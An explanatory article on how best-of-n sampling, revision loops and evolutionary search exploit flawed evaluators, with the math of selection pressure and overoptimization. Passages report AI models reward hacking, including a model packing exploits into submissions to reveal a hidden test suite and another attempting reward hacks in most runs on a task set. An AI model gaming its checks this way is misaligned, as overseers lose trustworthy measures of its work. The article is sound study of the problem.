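# Specification gaming produced by inference-time search and revision loops

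## Searching against a flawed score while the model stays fixed

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated measure while missing its purpose. AI researchers have mostly studied it as something a system learns in training, when an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, or weights, to earn more reward. It can also arise after training. A user can ask a trained language model for many answers and keep the one that an automatic scorer rates highest, or have the model rewrite one answer until the score stops rising. Researchers call this inference-time search, where "inference" means running a trained model. If the scorer has a flaw, the search tends to settle on answers that score well because of that flaw.

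Suppose one model answers history questions and a second model, the judge, marks the answers. The judge gives every firmly worded answer a higher mark than every hedged one, and its marks are otherwise unrelated to whether the answers are right. A quarter of the first model's drafts are firmly worded, and these are no more likely to be right than the rest. A reader who asks for one draft gets a firm one 25 percent of the time. A reader who asks for eight and keeps the one with the highest mark gets a firm one if any of the eight is firm, which happens about 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), but the answer is no more likely to be right. The bias comes from selecting drafts by the judge's marks, since the model wrote each draft in response to the question alone.

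Real judges have flaws of this kind, though the flaws change as models improve. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing doubt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges 500 pairs in which the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant, and Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right one 99 percent of the time. When the wrong answer instead carried an invented academic citation, Claude's rate fell to 79 percent, and that of Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, fell to 51 percent, which is about chance. An updated version of the history example would therefore use drafts with invented references.

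Those planted pairs measure the flaw without any search. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested the effect of selection by having a small Llama model write several responses to each prompt and keeping the top-scoring one. The share of winners with bold text or bulleted lists rose with the number of responses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran a similar test on programming, where correctness is easier to check. Qwen3-1.7B wrote sixteen programs for each of 120 problems and then judged whether each program looked correct. Unit tests (small automatic checks), which the judge never saw, determined whether it was. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose among sixteen, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 percent. The model that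 wrote the programs stayed fixed, so the gap grew because the judge selected programs that already looked correct to it, not because the programs became more persuasive.

### The terms and where they come from

A *generator* is any model or random process that proposes candidate outputs. In Zhou's experiment, it is the model that writes the programs. The *evaluator* is whatever scores or accepts candidates. Zhou's evaluator is the judge, but others may be a test suite, a simulator, a scoring program or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers humans would prefer. The *proxy score* is the number the evaluator gives, which the search tries to raise. *True quality* is how well an output does what the people who set the task wanted. Usually nobody can compute it directly, so experimenters approximate it with a *held-out test*, a check that the search never sees and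 cannot select on. Zhou used unit tests for this. An *exploit* is an output, or a feature of one, that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator.

A judge's prompt is as much a part of the evaluator as the model is. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes an experiment that made one of two candidates more assertive and measured how far the verdicts moved. They moved by at most 2 percentage points under one way of prompting the judge and by 8 to 14 under another.

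Many writers call specification gaming *reward hacking*, and they disagree about how bad the outcome must be for either term to apply. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, require true quality to fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, count any marked divergence between the two, even if quality only stagnates. Zhou's programs, which stayed flat at 27 to 29 percent, meet only the looser definition. That definition fits search better, because someone who generates sixteen drafts and gets a far more favourable verdict on a program that is no better has a problem, even if the program is no worse.

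The idea comes from economics. Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when policymakers base policy on it. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, lists four ways this can happen. First, the measure may track the goal only loosely, as height tracks skill at basketball. Second, selecting hard for the measure may lead into a range where its link to the goal no longer holds. Third, the measure and the goal may share a cause without either producing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, where selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. Fourth, an agent may manipulate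 the measure. Only this last route requires an agent that takes account of the measure, and the history example did not involve one.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, popularised the term specification gaming with a public list of about 30 cases in 2018. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined it as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without the intended outcome. In one of their cases, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues blamed the specification rather than the learning algorithm. If they are right, the failure does not require learning, and any process that can find high-scoring outputs might also turn the block over.

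### Four loops

People run searches of this kind because they often work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges choose among a frozen model's answers to medical and scientific questions. A separate grader scored the chosen answers 7.8 points higher than a single answer when there were four candidates, and 17.2 points higher when there were forty. The grader was itself a language model, so any flaw it shared with the judges would have inflated the measured gain. But the judges marked answers against criteria written for each question, which leaves less room for error than asking only whether a program is correct, as Zhou did.

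The common search methods differ in how much information about the evaluator reaches the next candidate. In best-of-n sampling, none does. The generator writes n candidates independently for the same prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. This cannot create an exploit that the generator does not already write, but it can make an existing one more common. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), that requires the unwanted trait to be over-represented among the highest-scoring candidates. The size of the increase depends on n. Zhang and colleagues also tried beam search, in which the evaluator scores unfinished answers and the generator continues only the highest-rated ones. The generator still receives no scores, but the evaluator's earlier choices determine which text it continues.

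Resampling until a check passes replaces the ranking with a yes-or-no verdict. The generator writes a candidate, the evaluator accepts or rejects it, and the program returns the first accepted candidate or gives up after a set number of tries. Each verdict carries one bit of information about the evaluator. If the program discards rejected candidates and shows the generator nothing, that bit only determines whether the loop continues. The danger is a *false positive*, a wrong output that the evaluator accepts, because it ends the search just as a correct output would. Zhou's judge gave only accept-or-reject verdicts, so choosing among sixteen programs was nearly the same procedure.

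Once the generator can see the results of its earlier attempts, it can use submissions to probe the scorer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a report from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden test suite.

Critique and revision gives the generator far more information from the evaluator, including its reasons in plain English, so later drafts respond to the evaluator's judgments, including the mistaken ones. Pan and colleagues started with human-written college application essays. A judge model scored each essay from 1 to 10 on four qualities and overall, and added written comments. An author model used the scores and comments to rewrite the essay, which went back to the judge, for five rounds in all. The same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both roles under different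 instructions. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores stayed high while human readers gave the last versions lower marks. Gaming that develops through feedback in a model's context is called *in-context reward hacking*. Revision does not always lead to it. When Zhang and colleagues allowed a single round of judge-guided revision, their separate grader gave higher average marks in all eight settings.

Evolutionary search keeps its record outside the model, in a retained population:

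1. The program starts with a set of candidates, and the evaluator scores each one.
2. It discards most of the low scorers.
3. It makes new candidates by altering or combining the survivors, either at random or by showing them to a language model and asking for something better.
4. The new candidates join the population, and the round repeats, sometimes thousands of times.

None of this requires knowledge of the evaluator, yet the population comes to reflect what the evaluator rewards. A candidate that scores slightly higher because of a flaw survives, and its descendants build on it. A run can therefore assemble, in small steps, an exploit that would almost never appear in a single draft. Best-of-n can't build up an exploit this way because each draft starts from scratch.

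### What "without training" means

"Without training" means only that no step in these loops updates the generator's weights and that nobody trains a later model on the winning candidates. The prompt, the conversation, the stored population and any saved notes may still change. If these are reset, the generator's next draft comes from the same *reference distribution* as its first, which is the spread of outputs it gives before any selection.

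The phrase does not mean that the model is a blank. Current models have been through long training on scored tasks, and some bring habits of cheating with them. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one set of software tasks. Put a loop around a model like that and the exploit may already be there in the first draft, in which case the search deserves little of the blame. The way to find out is to count how often the exploit appears in single drafts and compare that with how often it appears after the search. (Whether the model in any sense means to cheat is a separate question.)

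Gaming learned in training differs in that it changes the generator. In Zhou's paper, Qwen3-4B answered grade-school maths problems and judged its own answers, and a training algorithm then shifted its weights towards the kind it had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. On a subset of the problems, an untouched copy of the original judge accepted 65 percent of the model's wrong answers before this training and 89 percent after it. The errors themselves had become more convincing, and the model would go on producing them even without a judge. The programming experiment used a different task and a smaller model, so the sizes of the two effects can't show whether search or training is worse. The experiments do show that selection finds the convincing errors a model already makes, while training teaches the model to make more of them.

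A wrong date in a model's only draft is an ordinary mistake, but it becomes an exploit when a search keeps it because the evaluator rates it above the right one. A search can also disappoint without any gaming. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each and found that it captured only 21 percent of the gain that perfect choice would have brought over random choice. The scores were so coarse that two thirds of the comparisons between answers ended in a tie, and this poor discrimination is enough to explain the result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, beam search on science questions did worse than a single direct answer, but the shortfall shrank as the search grew, whereas gaming should get worse with more search. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because even when a score's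 errors are random, the search favours candidates that happen to be scored too high.

An outside attack can use the same flaws. An attacker writes text to fool someone else's evaluator, whereas the text in a search loop comes from the operator's own generator and need not look like an attack. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text. It kept the image, question and answer fixed and found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as far, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. Screening text from outsiders therefore doesn't protect against a search loop, because the loop generates every candidate internally.

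## Selection pressure and why the winning score is too high

Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the drafts, so a percentile u can replace each proxy score, where u is the share of the generator's drafts for that prompt that score no higher. A draft at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90 percent of those drafts. If no two drafts tie, the percentile of a single random draft is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever scale the evaluator uses.

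The winner of n independent drafts scores below percentile u (written as a fraction) only if all n drafts do, which has probability uⁿ. The slope of uⁿ, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is the winner's probability density. It gives the factor by which selection makes an output at percentile u more or less common. With four drafts, this factor is 4 at the very top and 0.5 at the median. The winner's average percentile is n/(n+1), or 0.8 for four drafts and 0.99 for a hundred.

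Best-of-n selection multiplies an exploit's probability by at most n. If an exploit appears in one draft in a million, best-of-100 returns it, on average, in at most one run in ten thousand.

### Measuring the pressure

*Selection pressure* is how far a search moves the returned outputs away from the reference distribution and towards high proxy scores. Researchers usually measure it with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the search made each output, averaged over the returned outputs and expressed in nats. A search that returned a random draft from the top-scoring tenth would make each of those drafts ten times likelier, so its KL divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

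For best-of-n the factor is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln u over winners is −1/n. Therefore

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

That gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each further 2.3 nats requires ten times as many drafts.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a generator that writes one of two answers with equal probability and an evaluator that prefers one of them. Best-of-n can at most double the frequency of the preferred answer, so the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. The derivation above wrongly treats every draft as a distinct point on the percentile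 scale. A common answer covers a wide stretch of that scale, and choosing between two copies of it changes nothing.

If the generator's likeliest output has probability δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1, as it normally is for an essay or a long program, where the same text almost never comes up twice. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found a large error at about twenty drafts. The formula also overstates the pressure from a judge that gives many tied scores, such as the coarse one Landesberg tested, because choosing randomly among tied drafts adds no selection pressure.

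The formula is simpler when the loop resamples until a draft reaches a threshold score. If a share w of drafts reaches it, the KL divergence is ln(1/w) and the loop needs 1/w drafts on average. A threshold that one draft in a hundred reaches gives 4.6 nats, about one nat more than best-of-100 for the same average number of drafts. The divergence is higher because every accepted draft comes from the top 1 percent, while the best of a hundred drafts falls outside the top 1 percent about 37 percent of the time.

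None of these numbers depends on how good the evaluator is. Working out how selection affects true quality also requires the average true quality of drafts at each percentile of the evaluator's score. If that average keeps rising up to the highest percentile, generating more drafts always improves the expected quality of the winner. If it falls near the top, selection with a large enough n will mostly return drafts from the range where it has fallen.

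### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Even when higher scores go with better outputs, the winning score tends to be too high. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described this problem in oil lease auctions in 1971, and *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their reasoning. Several companies bid for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average but vary widely, because nobody can see how much oil there is. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner's experts probably guessed too high. The problem gets worse with more rivals, and the three engineers wrote that a bidder who beats fifty others should feel ill.

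Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. Thaler reports that the students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. The winner can therefore overpay even when the typical guess is too low.

Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder either loses money or makes a smaller profit than estimated. Search can likewise select an output that is worse than a single unselected draft would have been, or one that is better than a single draft but not as good as its score indicates. The analogy with auctions ends there, because bidders can protect themselves by bidding less and sampling drafts involves no equivalent adjustment.

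A closer match is the *optimizer's curse*, which James Smith and Robert Winkler described in 2006. It concerns one decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each option has a true value, which the decision-maker doesn't know, and an estimated value.
2. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that for any option fixed in advance the errors average out to zero.
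3. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate. Its estimate is therefore at least as high as that of the option that is truly best.
4. The true value of the picked option is at most that of the truly best option.
5. It follows from 3 and 4 that the error in the picked option's estimate is at least as large as the error in the truly best option's estimate.
6. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the errors, so by 2 the error in its estimate averages zero. The error in the picked option's estimate must then average zero or more, and it averages more than zero whenever the errors can change the choice.

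The proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) takes only a few lines. It doesn't assume that the errors are independent or follow a particular distribution. It does assume that the scores are unbiased, which is a demanding requirement, and a language-model judge that favors confident prose doesn't meet it. But if the judge is too generous on average, that raises the winning score even further above the true value.

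Smith and Winkler calculated that if the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce this excess, though less than *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) stated. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average excess from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

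Errors that all the drafts share do less harm. If a judge is lenient on one prompt, it raises every draft's score and the ranking stays the same. Only the part of the error that differs between drafts can cause the wrong draft to rank first.

### When the score is half noise

Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winning score among 100 candidates averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Because quality and error vary equally, on average half of the winning score is quality and half is error. The winner's true quality therefore averages about 1.8.

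| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality | True quality if the evaluator made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The overestimate grows with n, from 0.73 at four drafts to 2.29 at a thousand. True quality grows just as fast, so this is not *overoptimization*, in which search goes so far that true quality falls while the proxy score still rises. A user here should draw as many drafts as the budget allows but distrust the winning score. (Methods for correcting the score are covered later, under ways to limit the gaming.) The overestimate causes harm only when someone acts on the number, for instance by releasing a program because its score passed a target.

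When quality and error are both normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. If the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of quality, the share is one tenth. Zhou's programming judge seems to be such a case, since choosing among sixteen programs raised the judge's pass rate far more than the proportion of programs that worked.

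Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this variance rule. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and scored every version on 600 held-out questions. They then picked the best of each four on a small random sample of those questions and checked it on the rest. With samples of 16 questions, the winner's true advantage over its group's average was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. The normal model's prediction of this ratio was off by 0.064 on average. The prediction was too high when an occasional rewrite was disastrous, because a few extreme cases make the variance a poor measure of how the rest vary.

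### Errors with heavy tails

The even split between quality and error depends on how rare large errors are, and under a normal distribution they are extremely rare. A draft could score 10 with quality 5 and error 5, or with quality 0 and error 10, but the first is about 70 billion times more likely. A draft with a very high score is therefore almost always both good and lucky.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Financial returns are a standard example. If scoring errors have a heavy tail, a very high score is more likely to come from an enormous error alone than from a large error combined with high quality, so the drafts with the highest scores are mostly ordinary drafts with enormous errors.

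In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyzed a search that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold, assuming that errors in the score are independent of true quality. They proved that as the threshold rises without limit, average true quality does too, provided the errors have light enough tails and quality has no ceiling. They also proved that if the errors have heavy tails and the tails of quality are sufficiently lighter, average true quality returns to the level of an unselected draft, however high the scores, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

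A simpler example shows how this happens during a search. Suppose true quality is standard normal and the evaluator's score equals it, except in one draft per thousand, where a bug adds 100 points regardless of quality. A batch of 100 drafts usually contains no such draft, and the winner's true quality averages 2.3, compared with 2.5 under a perfect evaluator. A batch of 1,000 contains at least one 63 percent of the time, and the average falls to 1.4. At 3,000 drafts it is 0.9. With still more drafts the average recovers, because several drafts now have the bug and the evaluator ranks them correctly against each other. A heavy tail is like an endless series of such bugs, each rarer and larger than the last, so each recovery ends when a larger error appears.

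(The recovery also bears on a theorem from Khalaf and colleagues, by which true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. In the bug example it changes direction twice. The theorem needs an extra condition, for instance that average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.)

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. Developers who train a model against a reward model usually penalise its KL divergence from the original model, hoping that a model that stays close to the original can't exploit the reward model much. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy score has a heavy tail, some distribution of outputs has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the chance that a draft scores above t is 1/t³, and a model writes as before except that one in 10,000 of its answers scores above a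 million. Its average score rises by at least 100, but its KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats, roughly a two-hundredth of the figure for best-of-4. Best-of-n would need an n of at least 100 trillion to produce such outputs this often, because they start out at one in a billion billion and it multiplies their frequency by at most n. The theorem doesn't imply that training would find these outputs, but it does show that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small amount of gaming.

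### Testing the assumptions

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, the scores were close to normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring strings didn't reveal a heavy tail either. The best string scored 2.2 against an average of 0.3, but the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that using it in 1 percent of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by roughly 0.02.

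This is only partly reassuring. Both reward models were small, and Kwa and colleagues could plot only the scores, because measuring the errors requires knowing the true quality. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but it can still have a rare flaw that lets a bad output score 10. A scoring program or simulator with no maximum score has less protection.

The assumption that errors are independent of true quality is the weaker one. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality and the errors have light tails, but only mediocre drafts, those with true quality between −1 and 1, receive any error (normal, with a standard deviation of 2). Drafts that score above 1 have an average true quality of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because most drafts that score above 3 are mediocre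 ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average approaches 0 as the threshold keeps rising, but the correct limit is 1, because the better mediocre drafts need smaller errors to pass. With either limit, average quality falls for a while as the threshold rises and does not keep improving indefinitely, even though nothing in the example has a heavy tail.

They suspect that something like this explains the drop in quality that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

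For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe a form of dependence that seems easy to come by. Let the scores of right answers and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, with a higher average for right answers but a wider spread for wrong ones. With a few drafts the averages matter most, and best-of-n favours right answers. With many drafts the spreads matter most, and the top score eventually belongs to a wrong answer almost every time. Yano and colleagues estimate that wrong answers catch up when n is around

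exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover then comes at about 7 drafts if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. The formula is a rough guide that leaves out, among other things, how often the generator is right. Even so, a user who knows only that right answers score higher on average cannot tell whether best-of-100 is safe.

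### Why the formula fails for revision loops

The best-of-n formula assumes n independent drafts from one distribution. Under that assumption, selection can make no output more than n times as likely as it was in a single draft. This bound no longer holds in a revision loop, because the second draft depends on the score of the first.

A revision loop can find an exploit far more often than best-of-n sampling with the same number of evaluations, because it uses each score to decide what to try next. Suppose an exploit requires twenty yes-or-no choices to be exactly right, and the score rises a little with each right choice. A generator that makes each choice at random produces the exploit about once in a million drafts, so best-of-21 returns it at most about 21 times in a million. A loop that starts from one random draft, flips one choice at a time and keeps each flip that raises the score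 has the complete exploit every time after 21 evaluations. The KL divergence of the loop's output from the generator's distribution is 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, whereas the best-of-n formula with n = 21 gives 2.1.

The KL divergence between a loop's final outputs and single drafts is still defined, but it is hard to compute for a language model because it requires summing the probabilities of every sequence of drafts and comments that could lead to a given text. It would also reflect changes unrelated to the score. For example, if a critic's comments lead to shorter paragraphs, the outputs move far from the distribution of single drafts even if paragraph length doesn't affect the score.

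Even simpler methods can apply different amounts of pressure at the same KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach a given improvement and to reach the point where overoptimization began.

Even when the evaluator's noise is independent, a loop that keeps a revision only when it scores better can lower average true quality, which best-of-n can't do. If a revision makes a text worse by one standard deviation of the evaluator's error, it will still appear to be an improvement about 16 percent of the time, and the loop will then keep it. Hu and Tang show that if all revisions are equally harmful and the loop tests them on fresh questions each round, true quality falls steadily while every accepted change raises the score. The premise that revisions are harmful isn't far-fetched, since in their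 experiments, after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39 percent of further rewrites were improvements.

Most real loops reuse the same test questions, so a version that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and the next revision has to beat it. With 16 questions, later accepted changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in the fresh-question model. The luck still accumulated: in Hu and Tang's preregistered study, the final instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop selected on 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. The outright decline in quality seen in some of their exploratory runs did not recur.

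## When more search lowers true quality

Random errors make the winning score too high, but in best-of-n sampling they don't usually make the winner worse than a single draft. That happens only if the evaluator has a flaw concentrated among the drafts it scores highest. Such a flaw can be too rare to notice in single drafts and still determine most of the winners in large searches.

### A flaw in one draft out of a hundred

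Suppose one draft in 100 has a true quality of −1 but contains an exploit that always wins the judge's vote. The other 99 have standard normal quality, and the judge ranks them correctly against each other. This judge is excellent by ordinary standards. It prefers the better of two random drafts 98 percent of the time, and the percentile it assigns a draft has a correlation of 0.94 with true quality.

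Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever at least one of the n drafts contains it. If q is the share of drafts with the exploit, a single draft avoids it with probability 1 − q, and n independent drafts all avoid it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of returning an exploit is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

When n is much smaller than 1/q, this chance is close to nq, the most that selection from n drafts can raise it to. With q = 0.01, the chance passes one half at 69 drafts.

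If no exploit turns up, the winner is the best of n clean drafts, and its quality averages m, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The winner's average true quality is then

(1 − q)ⁿ × m − [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

| Drafts (n) | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Average quality if no exploit turns up | Average quality overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
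| 10 | 10% | 1.54 | 1.30 |
| 17 | 16% | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| 50 | 39% | 2.25 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.51 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 87% | 2.75 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3.24 | −1.00 |

The winner's true quality peaks, on average, at about 17 drafts. The seventeenth draft raises the quality of the best clean draft by 0.028 on average. It also has a 1 percent chance of being an exploit, which would replace a winner worth about 1.79 with one worth −1, an expected loss of 0.028. After that, each extra draft lowers the winner's average quality. On average, the winner from 100 drafts is worse than the winner from two, and beyond about 130 drafts the winner is worse than a single draft. The judge's scores don't show this decline, because exploits score highest.

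Even at the n that gives the best average quality, about one in six returned answers is an exploit. The improvement in the other answers outweighs this gaming.

Making the exploit rarer delays the peak but doesn't remove it. If one draft in 1,000 contains the exploit, true quality peaks at about 100 drafts, and if one in 10,000 does, it peaks at about 700. Even if the exploit's true quality were 0, the same as an average draft, the peak would only move from 17 drafts to 23, because the harm comes mostly from losing the good draft that would otherwise have won. Unlike in the earlier example of a scoring bug, quality never recovers at larger n, because every exploit here is equally poor and the judge has no better one to pick.

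### The first measured curves

Testing whether real evaluators behave like this is expensive, because someone has to rate the true quality of a great many winners. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by replacing the human raters with a model. Their "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), stood in for true quality. It compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and always marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers generated 100,000 such comparisons, set a tenth aside for checking, and used the rest to train the evaluators, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. For each n, they recorded the winner's gold score.

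The gold score first rose with n and then fell. A simple formula fitted the curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference distribution, which for large n is close to ln n − 1 nats. Then the gain in gold score over a single draft is

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the evaluator. The formula is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The gain is back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice as far in d and so four times as far in KL divergence.

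Because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, quality declines slowly as drafts are added. If quality peaked at 4 nats, or about 150 drafts, the formula implies it would fall back to the single-draft level at 16 nats, or about 24 million drafts. In the one-in-100 example, quality falls much more steeply and returns to its starting level at only about twice the KL divergence of the peak. The formula therefore describes how these reward models failed and isn't a general law of best-of-n. An evaluator with one decisive flaw can produce a steeper decline.

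Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then tested it by running best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it held beyond the original range. Nobody has derived it from first principles, however. Gao and colleagues could not find an equally good formula for the proxy score, which rose roughly in proportion to d.

The two coefficients correspond to different kinds of error. In the earlier example where half of the score was noise, true quality rises by about 0.93 for each unit of d and never falls, so α is about 0.93 and β is about zero. This noise lowers α, so true quality rises less with each unit of search than the score does. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to search reaching unusual responses, unlike anything the evaluator was trained on, where its scores stop tracking quality.

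Larger evaluators had a smaller β. Both coefficients changed by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the evaluator's parameters, so the researchers could predict the height of the peak for a given size. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, evaluators of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while four times as much fresh data improved it substantially.

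Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same evaluator for both. The larger generator started from a higher gold score and gained less from the search, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but in this experiment a better generator gave no protection against a weak evaluator.

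Using a gold model makes the experiment cheaper but limits what it can show. The gold model comes from the same family as the evaluators, so they may share mistakes that a person would catch, and its labels were perfectly consistent, unlike human labels. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

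### How often the curve can turn

The *hacking threshold* is the amount of search beyond which true quality begins to fall. Khalaf and colleagues introduced the term along with the theorem that quality has at most one turning point as search increases. Under that theorem, a user who saw quality begin to fall could stop there, confident that no larger search would do better.

The theorem covers any search with a single setting, such as n, that meets three conditions:

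- Raising the setting must favour high-scoring outputs consistently. Going from 10 drafts to 20 multiplies the frequency of an output at percentile u by 2u¹⁰, which is larger the higher the percentile.
- The rate at which the logarithm of an output's frequency responds to the setting must also rise with the percentile. For best-of-n this rate is 1/n + ln u, which does.
- True quality must have an upper and a lower limit.

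Because true quality has at most one turning point as search increases, it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Khalaf and colleagues call a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking" and a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is misleading because quality can also rise throughout, in which case more search always helps. The theorem does not imply that every imperfect evaluator eventually fails.

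Even the claim of a single turning point needs the extra condition noted earlier, that average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Consider an evaluator for questions with right and wrong answers that breaks this condition. Drafts in the bottom half of its ranking are wrong, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are right, those from there up to the 99.9th are persuasive but wrong, and the top 0.1 percent are right again. This still meets the theorem's own three conditions, and the chance that best-of-n returns a right answer is

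0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The figures are 40 percent for one draft, 61 percent for three, 5 percent for fifty and 99 percent for five thousand. A user who stopped after the first decline would miss by far the best results. The proof has a gap in its last step, which relies on Samuel Karlin's classical theorem about sign changes. That theorem concerns a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with n.

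The one-in-100 example meets the extra condition because quality rises steadily up to the 99th percentile and then drops. But a user can't check the condition from the evaluator's scores alone, and the top of the ranking has the fewest drafts to examine.

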